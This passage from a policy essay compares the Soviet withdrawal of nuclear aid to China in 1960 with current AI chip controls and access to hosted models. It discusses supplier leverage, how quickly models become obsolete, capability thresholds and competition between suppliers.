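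The chip controls seem to have had the effect that Xi's lesson implies. Caixin Global (2025) reports that they spurred Huawei and Cambricon to develop their own chips, and that the state's plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes technological self-reliance. But DW notes that Beijing had set this goal years earlier, in its Made in China 2025 plan, and that the controls made Beijing move faster. The 1960 cutoff probably had a similar effect on the Chinese bomb.

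Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium about three and a half years after the Soviet engineers left. Three and a half years after the first broad chip controls, Chinese AI companies still did not have enough chips to serve their customers, although they had built good models. Fortune (2025) describes how DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with a powerful, cheap model at the start of 2025 despite the controls. The controls have so far limited how much AI China can run more than how good its AI is, so officials in both countries can find support for their positions in the record.

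Western researchers seldom need the Soviet case for the questions they usually ask. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate proposals on catastrophic risk and international security, where the obvious precedents are treaties and inspections. Dennis and colleagues use the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show that safety rules can create a lasting inequality between those with a technology and those without it.

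### Where the comparison fails

A diffusion plant can run without its supplier. In August 1960 the staff at Lanzhou had the buildings and machines and could learn the rest by studying them, whereas a customer of a hosted model has nothing to study once the supplier closes the account. The form of Soviet aid most like a hosted model is the uranium hexafluoride that Moscow promised and never sent, except that China would have kept any gas that arrived. A country could therefore lose a hosted model more suddenly than China lost Soviet aid in 1960, and the 1960 cutoff is a better guide to the loss of chips, weights or teachers.

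A bomb also differs from AI because even an old design can make a country a nuclear power. The Soviet design of 1951 was thirteen years old when China tested its bomb, and a copy would still have destroyed a city. AI models become outdated much faster. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as an example of a system available only to paying customers, and by late 2026 it was well out of date. A recipient that keeps old weights after a cutoff still has a working model, but it falls further behind with each new release. This gives AI suppliers a lasting influence that Khrushchev lacked, because China did not need a better Soviet bomb every year.

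Some uses of AI, however, do have a threshold beyond which a better model adds little. Once a model can reliably find aircraft in a satellite photograph, a supplier gains almost nothing by withholding a better one. The same would be true of a model that could give a terrorist enough help to make a biological weapon. The Soviet comparison holds quite well for such uses, and withdrawing access after the threshold has been reached has little effect. Suppliers have the most influence in ordinary economic competition, where customers want the newest model, and the least over the dangers that safety agreements are meant to prevent.

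Unlike China in the 1950s, which had no alternative supplier, many countries that want AI today can choose between suppliers. Dennis and colleagues point to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which promises shared benefits, and to an American partnership that pledged $100 million to widen access in developing countries. If either Washington or Beijing cuts off a small country, the other may take it on as a customer. This competition protects recipients but makes it harder for either supplier to insist on safety conditions.

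AI is also useful for far more than weapons, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* treats as one of the main differences from nuclear technology. A government that cut off a country's AI to stop a weapons project would also affect its hospitals, schools and offices. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 exempts one civilian use, the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Khrushchev did not try to separate civilian from military aid in 1960, when he recalled the specialists in every field, including the nuclear industry.
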